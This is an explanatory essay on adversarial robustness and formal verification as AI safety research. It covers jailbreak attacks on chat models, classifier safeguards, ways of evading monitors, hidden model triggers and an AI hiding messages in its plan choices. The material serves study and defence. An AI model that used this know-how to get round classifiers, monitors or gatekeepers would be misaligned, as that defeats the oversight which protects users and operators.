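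Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way because they behave almost linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that claim with measurements showing that a network's response is unusually non-linear in the directions attackers choose. The linear model shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

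### Training against an attacker

The obvious remedy is to train the network on altered images. When Goodfellow and colleagues did so, one network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into a general problem, which became the field's standard formulation:

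min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the network's weights, which the trainer controls.
- x is an image and y its correct label. Both come from D, the population of images that the network should handle, and E is the average over that population.
- δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image. S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than ε.
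- L is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong label.

The attacker looks for the permitted change to each image that raises its loss the most, and the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses low.

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best move is the one calculated above. With ε again at 0.01, one classifier might be right by a margin of 3 and have absolute weights that add up to 1,000. Another might be right by a margin of only 1 but have absolute weights that add up to 50. Ordinary training favours the first because its margin is larger. The worst permitted change reduces the first classifier's margin by 10, to −7, and the second's by 0.5, to 0.5, so adversarial training favours the second. Making a classifier more robust can therefore reduce its performance on ordinary inputs, and researchers have found such a reduction in practice.

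Deep networks have no such shortcut, so the trainer approximates the worst change with an automated search, then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues' best digit classifier was more than 89 per cent accurate under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 46 per cent. They concluded that secure networks were within reach and invited others to attack theirs. However, a search can miss a change that fools the network, and most of the networks for which researchers have proved that no such change exists are small.

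### A precise game with little at stake

The formula gave academics a score to improve, and they wrote many papers trying to improve it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, questioned whom this work protected. It found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The group looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and pirates who stream a boxing match can crop the picture because their viewers don't mind.

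Success under these rules did not carry over to other rules. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry's digit classifier, which nobody had broken under the standard rules, and changed only the background of each image, by as much as they liked. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's robustness fell to zero. Goodfellow had meant small changes to be a toy problem that was easy to score and hoped that solutions would generalise, but the best solutions were the ones that optimised the score directly.

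This complaint was about ordinary computer security, but it applies more strongly to catastrophic risk. If the standard problem did not describe a spammer, it described an AI system with aims of its own even less well, so a safety researcher could reasonably read the literature and find nothing to use.

The defences also kept failing by their own standards. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had broken many of them, gave alignment researchers a gloomy review of the field in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years. The best results on CIFAR-10 had improved steadily up to 2020 and then levelled off. He also showed a recording in which he broke a defence from a leading security conference by changing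 one character in the test code. After the change, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent on unaltered images.

Carlini was most troubled that this had happened on an easy problem. Anyone can check an image defence with the same mathematics that trains the network, and he said he could do it in two days. He advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that required solving adversarial examples along the way.

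Many in AI safety also stayed away from adversarial robustness because they expected the problem to go away without their help. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit founded in 2022, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the community had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. The assumption is plausible. A slightly altered photo of a cat can make a classifier label it guacamole, but it does not fool people, so a network that sees as well as a person might not be fooled either. The assumption also implied that a crowded field with slow progress was working on a problem that would not matter by the time AI became dangerous.

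The two fields stayed distant even though some of their researchers worked together. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a paper with Goodfellow, Carlini and others that proposed dropping the small-change rule. Interpretability had advanced through similar ties, but in adversarial robustness they led to a few joint papers, and most of the field kept working on small changes to images.

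### Three attempts to make the connection

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) was the first broad attempt to bring adversarial robustness into AI safety, and Hendrycks already worked in the field. The agenda, which left out interpretability, put robustness first among four problems for machine learning researchers to take up, ahead of monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which AI operates. Its emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events gave robustness researchers a reason to see their work as safety research. But inclusion in an agenda is the weakest degree of connection, and it did not show that existing robustness methods would prevent a catastrophe.

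Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, tested one of those methods. It saw the project as practice for work that future engineers would have to do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It was worried about a powerful system that behaves well almost always but fails disastrously once. Ordinary testing is bad at ruling this out. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million random trials without a failure, whereas someone deliberately searching for failures might find one in an afternoon.

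Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then ran three rounds of attacks on it.

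1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. This round added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the successful passages, which added another 12,514.
3. Contractors tried again with a tool that suggested changes of wording, and produced 4,904 more.

After the classifier was retrained, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. On ordinary passages the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447, the same number as before. Its threshold was set so cautiously that it also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, but the language model could generate another passage, and readers did not find the resulting stories noticeably worse.

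Doubling the time an attacker needs is a gain, but a small one for a project that had hoped to eliminate failures. After publication, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly dies violently, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent. Redwood added a note to its announcement saying the tone had been "overly positive".

Redwood's team concluded that it had retrained the classifier too rarely, which let contractors reuse a trick that worked, and that most of their examples were borderline injuries, which taught the classifier little about blatant ones. Much of the measured improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. The task was also a poor analogy for the catastrophes Redwood feared, because a small classifier could miss an injury by misunderstanding the sentence, whereas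 those catastrophes would require a model that understood exactly what it was doing.

The project left open the possibility that a much more capable system would be robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they thought a counterexample would be hardest to find there. KataGo plays far better than any person and learned by playing against itself, so it had faced an opponent of its own strength throughout training.

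The team trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how the copy evaluated any position but could not read its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the team blocked that trick, a newly trained adversary found a deeper fault in how KataGo assesses large, ring-shaped groups of stones. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72 per cent.

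The adversary lost to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go. Strong human players could learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs unaided. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the core weakness.

The Go result was a clear counterexample to the general rule that superhuman ability brings robustness, even though it covered only one game and the adversary could practise without limit against an opponent that could not adapt. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, based its 2023 essay on this result.

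The essay starts from the fact that most plans for aligning an advanced AI system use other AI models, or helpers, to train or check it. Training a chat model to earn high scores from a reward model, for example, is in effect a search for whatever the reward model overrates, much like the adversary's search for KataGo's blind spot. FAR.AI judged this danger to be high for methods that train the main system on a helper's scores, and lower for auditing tools such as interpretability, which the main system has less opportunity to learn to exploit. Robustness thus became a condition for other safety agendas to work, even without a human attacker.

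FAR.AI gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, 45 per cent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 per cent that nobody ever would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It was hopeful mainly because a transformed economy would pay heavily for a solution, and because cryptographers eventually built some ciphers that have held, after decades of failures. Yet so many people were already working on robustness itself that FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work if the AI systems helping with alignment were vulnerable. Even the strongest argument for the field's importance was therefore only partly a reason to join it.

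### From mislabelled images to jailbreaks

While safety researchers were making these arguments, AI companies began to face a robustness problem in their own products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users quickly found jailbreaks for it. In 2023 Andy Zou, Carlini and others developed an automated attack using openly available models and then tried it on commercial ones. It succeeded in 46.9 per cent of attempts on GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. Academics who had spent years studying robustness with images could now work on a problem that mattered to the largest AI companies.

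*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the new problem lacks most of the features that made the old one tractable.

| | Altered images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success for the attacker | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which has no formal definition |
| Permitted inputs | Small changes to a given image | Any text, over any number of turns |
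| Best attackers in early 2025 | Automated search | Skilled people |
| What a defence must preserve | Accuracy on a fixed test | Usefulness for almost any request |

Attacks on image classifiers were limited to small changes so that the picture kept its original content. If an attacker turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct. Researchers dropped this limit for attacks on language models because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them.

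Jailbreaks also gave robustness a simpler theory of impact than Redwood's or FAR.AI's. If a future model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its refusals would have to hold against people trying hard to get around them. People can accept this argument without taking a view on whether AI systems could have hidden aims.

Some safety researchers doubted that robustness research was a priority, because a company that runs its model as a service can monitor its users. If making a weapon takes 100 dangerous requests and a monitor has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The company would almost certainly catch the user, and could then close the account or call the police. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches or misses each request independently. An attacker who finds one disguise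 that reliably fools the monitor can use it 100 times, so the defence still depends on the monitor's robustness. Even so, monitoring gives the company an advantage that image researchers had usually ruled out by assuming that attackers had full access to the network and unlimited attempts.

### Guarding the model with classifiers

Anthropic had made strong safeguards a condition for releasing models with dangerous knowledge of weapons, and it built a defence that uses this advantage. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses separate classifiers to check what goes into the chat model and what comes out, so it does not depend on the model's own refusals. The classifiers can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. They learn from a large set of example conversations, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content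 to block and to allow. If a new danger comes up, the developer can revise the list and generate new examples.

The defence is mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a subject. Someone attempting a long technical process needs many answers, so an occasional lapse is less dangerous than a method that works every time. Preventing universal jailbreaks is a much easier target than Redwood's, which was to have no failures at all.

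Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking an early version. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if a grader found that it covered a set number of the key topics listed for that question, in enough technical detail to be useful. No tester found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers close to those of an unguarded model. However, this version refused too many harmless requests and required too much computation for everyday use. A later version refused only slightly more often than the unguarded model but still made answers noticeably more expensive. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, a few participants got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

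*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) presented a successor designed to be efficient enough for commercial use, with three main changes. "Exchange" classifiers read a reply together with the conversation that led to it, since a passage that looks innocent alone may answer a dangerous question. The system screens all traffic with a check that takes little compute and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. It also uses probes on the model's own activations, the simple tool that had outperformed sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests. The product therefore combines methods from interpretability and robustness, which had developed separately since 2013.

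Less than four years after Redwood's experiment with injured story characters, a frontier developer had staff working on adversarial robustness for real traffic. HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws, helped run the human testing. The British and American governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI attacked versions of the system. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, was one of two senior figures who guided the project.

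The defence covers only part of what safety researchers had wanted from robustness. It applies to chosen subjects on a service that the developer controls, and anyone who can download a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers. It also does not solve the problem FAR.AI described, in which a system learns to exploit the models that train it.

These events best fit the explanation that developers took up robustness when it became useful to them. The arguments of 2021 to 2023 came before Anthropic's classifiers and may have influenced the people who built them. But Redwood and FAR.AI had argued mainly from the dangers of misaligned AI, while companies took up robustness work to deal with misuse, which they had to address once the public could talk to their models.

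### Can anyone tell whether defences are improving?

Rando, Carlini and colleagues fear that the field will repeat the failures of its first decade in its second, and that researchers will be less likely to notice. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge may be wrong or may itself be open to attack. A defence that blocks everything the judge would call harmful gets a perfect score, even though it may let through any harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so when an attack stops working, researchers may not know whether the model has become more robust or the company has only patched that one attack.

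Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same diagnosis that February in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that researchers lost a basic check when they moved from images to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because he can replace it with a different picture, so if he fails, the test must contain a mistake. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limits on the attacker and no special defence in the model. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack, and published figures probably make models look safer than they are. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to test one type of harm at a time, on open models that others can examine, and to stay out of the contest over companies' latest products.

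One reply is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally started working on real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Rando and colleagues accept that work on real vulnerabilities is valuable. They want researchers to state whether they are trying to secure a product or advance scientific understanding, and they think advancing understanding requires narrow, well-defined problems, even if these are artificial.

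Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image errors, because a chat model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while an image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never apply that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a dangerous request into questions that are each harmless, which makes it hard to define what counts as avoiding an answer and even harder to test for it. Carlini conceded in his talk that text might be easier to defend than images, because it offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs, but he doubted that anyone could verify such a defence.

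The most practical reply is that newer models are clearly harder to break and that several imperfect layers may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that typical attacks now succeed less often, but they see little improvement against the best ones, and they warn that outsiders cannot check systems that are complicated and secret. This is a fair objection to calling a system secure, but a weaker one to measuring how much skilled effort an attack requires. Redwood measured the effort needed to break its classifier in minutes, while Anthropic measured it in thousands of hours for its own, and a company that can ban users has good reason to care about the difference. The two figures are not comparable, however, because the tasks, the testers and the definitions of success all differed. Such a figure also goes out of date quickly, because one person who finds a successful attack can share it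 with others who need no skill to use it.

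## Why has formal verification stayed marginal, and what is it now for?

A proof could in principle settle the contest between attackers and defenders, because it covers every input of a given kind, including those nobody has thought to try. That prospect gave formal verification an early place in AI safety. In January 2015 Daniel Dewey, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a set of research priorities for keeping AI beneficial, and thousands of people signed the accompanying open letter. The document's first technical heading was verification, followed by validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validity concerns whether that specification is the right one.

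Grants for safety research followed within months, but verification soon lost prominence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five problems in 2016 without including it, and Burden's account of the prominent directions in 2023 omitted it too. An early endorsement from famous researchers was evidently not enough to keep it prominent. Much of the reason is that researchers can prove very little about a large neural network.

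### Proving something about a neural network

The simplest way to verify a network is to work out the range of values that each neuron can take. For example, a network might have one input x, two neurons a and b, and one output y. Each neuron computes a sum and then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero.

a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, x)

y = a − b

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 2.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once.

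| Quantity | Reasoning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x | Given | −1 to 1 |
| a | x + 1 is between 0 and 2 | 0 to 2 |
| b | Negative values of x become 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y | Smallest a minus largest b, up to largest a minus smallest b | −1 to 2 |

Since y cannot exceed 2, the specification holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof doesn't cover an input of 1.1 or show whether 2.5 was a sensible limit.

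The output actually stays between 0 and 1, so if the limit were 1.5, the network would meet the requirement but this method would fail to prove it. The calculated bound is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent. For y to reach 2, a must be 2, which requires x to be 1, and b must be 0, which requires x to be 0 or less. In a deep network, the slack usually grows from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything useful.

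An exact method works through cases, which differ in whether each ReLU neuron passes its sum on or outputs zero. In each case, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. When x is negative, b is 0 and y is x + 1. Otherwise both neurons pass on their sums, and y is (x + 1) − x, which is 1. Two neurons allow at most four cases, but each added neuron doubles the maximum, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

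In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that handled networks of this size by putting off splitting neurons into cases as long as possible. It first looks for an input that would violate the specification while ignoring some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the broken rules one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. If it rules out a violation in every case, it has proved the specification.

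They applied Reluplex to a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The networks chose between a weak or strong turn, to the left or right, and reporting no conflict. The team proved, for example, that most of the networks would never report "no conflict" in a defined range of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found an input on which one network violated another requirement. The team showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion in computing time in the worst case.

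Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. From 2022 their annual international competition included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). But some of the tasks allowed changes to only one pixel, and a proof for one of these tasks shows only that small changes to one pixel of one photograph do not change the label. Frontier developers do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

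In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what these tools can usefully verify. He works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, and he maintains a widely used program for testing software against general properties. He added that computers round numbers, so a proof that treats a model's arithmetic as exact may not apply to the model that runs.

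Researchers can verify larger networks if they accept a weaker guarantee. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed a method in 2019 in which the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the answer. If a large enough share of the copies get that label, no small change to the original image could change the answer, except for a tiny probability that the random sample was misleading. The method works on full-sized photographs because it does not examine the network's neurons.

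Even if researchers could verify larger networks, they would still have to work out what to prove. The rule "a slightly altered photograph should keep its label" is precise, but Gilmer's group had found hardly any real attackers whom it would stop. Nobody knows how to define "never help anyone make a weapon" mathematically over all possible conversations, though it describes a real danger. The drone networks were good candidates for verification because their inputs were a few physical quantities and engineers already knew which recommendations were dangerous.

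### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed verifying what an AI system does without having to understand how it decides, which would avoid the problem of the network's size. Its 17 authors included Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, Barrett, who co-wrote Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples. A guaranteed safe system needs three components.

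- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance by capping the probability of a certain kind of accident.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system plans the flow of power through an electricity grid. The world model calculates the load on each line for any demand within a stated range, and the specification is that no line may carry more than its rated load. The AI must supply a proof with each plan, and a small, separate program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before any switch moves. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, so the operators do not have to trust the AI or understand its internals.

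The argument for this work is that testing is weak. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model that would be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

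A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 99 per cent for 100 steps, 90 per cent for 1,000 and 37 per cent for 10,000. Even a flawless proof therefore gives little assurance about a system that acts for a long time in a world its designers don't fully understand.

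Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the components still need much work. They rank world models on a scale from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Their scale for specifications ends with a description of everything humans might want in every context. They see no easy way to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what harm is. An easier specification might work until a capable system found ways to satisfy it while still causing harm.

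They respond less convincingly to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complex plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a system might have an accurate model that no person could read or check. It would also need only one plan that worked, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

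### Does the difficulty only move?

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objected that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson, another critic, gave the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally verified important properties of the software that landed it on Mars in 2021, but the proofs covered only faults inside the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, with the rest coming from hardware, the atmosphere and other factors outside the proofs.

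Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a safety proof can use that limit if it is correct. When people are hard to predict, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup controller if the two diverge. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main AI will always behave well.

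Ammann also had an answer for an actively hostile AI, which could hide a message or a scheme in its choice between several acceptable plans. If the verifier also proves that only one plan meets the specification, the AI can only supply that plan or refuse.

These replies work for a power grid, where physics limits what can happen and operators have long experience of bounding the rest, but much less well where people are the main source of uncertainty. As with the two-neuron network, a bound can be true and still too loose to prove what matters. A true bound on how people might respond to persuasion would have to allow for almost anything, so hardly any useful output would pass verification.

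Formal verification can leave the hardest part of a safety problem to whoever writes the specification. For example, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably could not make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a given sequence is harmless to humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant a simpler proof, that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. That proof is feasible, but the board would have to work out which sequences are harmless. The approach is still useful because people can inspect the list and an AI system cannot get the machine to make anything that isn't on it.

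Ammann agrees with the objection about the size of neural networks, but it does not apply to guaranteed safe AI. The objection about specifications does apply, and she concedes that natural language is too open a domain for the approach and that it would not be a promising way to build safe chatbots. She sees uses for it in grids, supply chains and research processes, and argues that many narrow applications could add up to a broad one. Frontier developers, however, sell chatbots and general-purpose agents, and a method that requires a different kind of AI product has little to offer a company deciding whether to release the one it has. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates pointed to closed, well-understood domains when they discussed feasibility and to the dangers of frontier AI when they discussed importance.

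### ARIA changes its plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is giving these ideas a serious trial through a £59 million programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Work began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would then help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. One part of the programme would make tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, a second would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would apply them to real problems. One team in the third part interviewed more than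 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon learn most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and told colleagues he would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the work immediately, and Dalrymple quickly agreed. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools.

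His forecast has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it largely on its own in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. In 2024 mathematicians had begun a community project to do the same, which they expected to take years. A specialist model trained with £18 million would probably have been obsolete before the programme ended.

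Progress in AI also undermined the rest of the plan. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general chat service. It had assumed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, which it now considers false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can download an equally capable model and run it without one. ARIA therefore dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical industries and made cybersecurity the main focus.

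Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. Ammann writes in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to improve societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures. Its first target is software. ARIA invited proposals until July 2026 from teams to build and verify security-critical components and from teams to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the public internet.

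ARIA credibly attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. Personal connections may also have made the new direction easier to choose. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive around this time, had led HACMS, an American defence programme. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard.

The case suggests that funding alone does not make a research programme central to AI safety. ARIA had a large budget, a director who had co-written the main proposal, and safety as its stated purpose. Two years later the programme was further from governing the deployment of frontier models than when it started. It still has more than a year to run, but its goal has changed from placing a barrier around powerful AI to strengthening the systems that such AI might attack.

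### Proofs that AI writes

Using AI to verify software is a different task from verifying an AI model. Reluplex proved statements about a neural network, whereas in the newer work a neural network writes proofs about ordinary programs. Nobody has to prove anything about the network itself, however large it is.

Formal verification used to take too much labour for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, verified by 2009. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or about half a day's work per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than proofs would have. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, because a language model's fabrications do little harm here. A small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects the bad ones, and the model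 tries again. This is the gatekeeper idea on a small scale, applied to a problem where people can state the requirement exactly.

Within a year, Anthropic had applied the idea to a large body of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. They chose 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds a library huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes.

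Such a test can be turned into a specification with little extra work. The fuzz test checks that the program does not crash on the inputs tried, and the specification requires that it not crash on any input up to a certain size. Claude had to prove this about the compiled program, the machine instructions that the chip executes, so a compiler mistake could not invalidate the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs and to all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has well over 100 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all.

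| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What was verified | One operating-system kernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Who wrote the proofs | Specialists, over 20 person-years | Claude |
| Length of proofs | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Main property | The code does everything its specification says | The program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |

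The most important difference is in the last row. The seL4 team proved that the kernel behaves correctly, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass Anthropic's test. Its proofs also do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, and they assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip that is easier to describe formally than those in most laptops and servers. The gain in scale is still enormous, and crashes of this kind matter because attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a computer.

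Failed proofs were also useful, because the reason Claude could not prove a program safe was sometimes a real bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the project found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents, where certain inputs could make the library write beyond the memory set aside for them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. This is closer to the kind of correctness the seL4 team established.

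Other groups soon went beyond some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the chip design used in most servers. The two security companies used frontier models guided by human experts. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind verified the code library behind the messaging service Signal (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). They proved properties that matter directly to users, such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

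The Signal project divided the work according to what people needed to check. One AI agent wrote specifications with human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because Lean checks them. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of how the chip behaves, and Lean cannot check whether these are accurate. An error in them could make a valid proof worthless, so people need to check them.

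As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main source of doubt. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Anthropic's coding product asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not show that the code is correct, since a proof applies only to the model and specification that someone chose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream but still feels little confidence on hearing that a system is "formally verified". The 2015 priorities raised the same question under the name of validity, asking whether developers had built the right system. Software engineers can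 make more progress on it than AI safety researchers could, because a useful software requirement can be as short as "no input crashes this program".

### What verified software can do for AI safety

Two frontier developers now have staff working on formal verification, though this didn't come about in the way its advocates in AI safety had planned. At Anthropic, the work is done by the Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, and Carlini, the critic of adversarial defences, is one of the researchers. The team says AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so the usual defences no longer suffice. This fits the explanation based on usefulness, because companies adopted verification after their own models had created an urgent security problem and had become good enough at writing proofs to help solve it.

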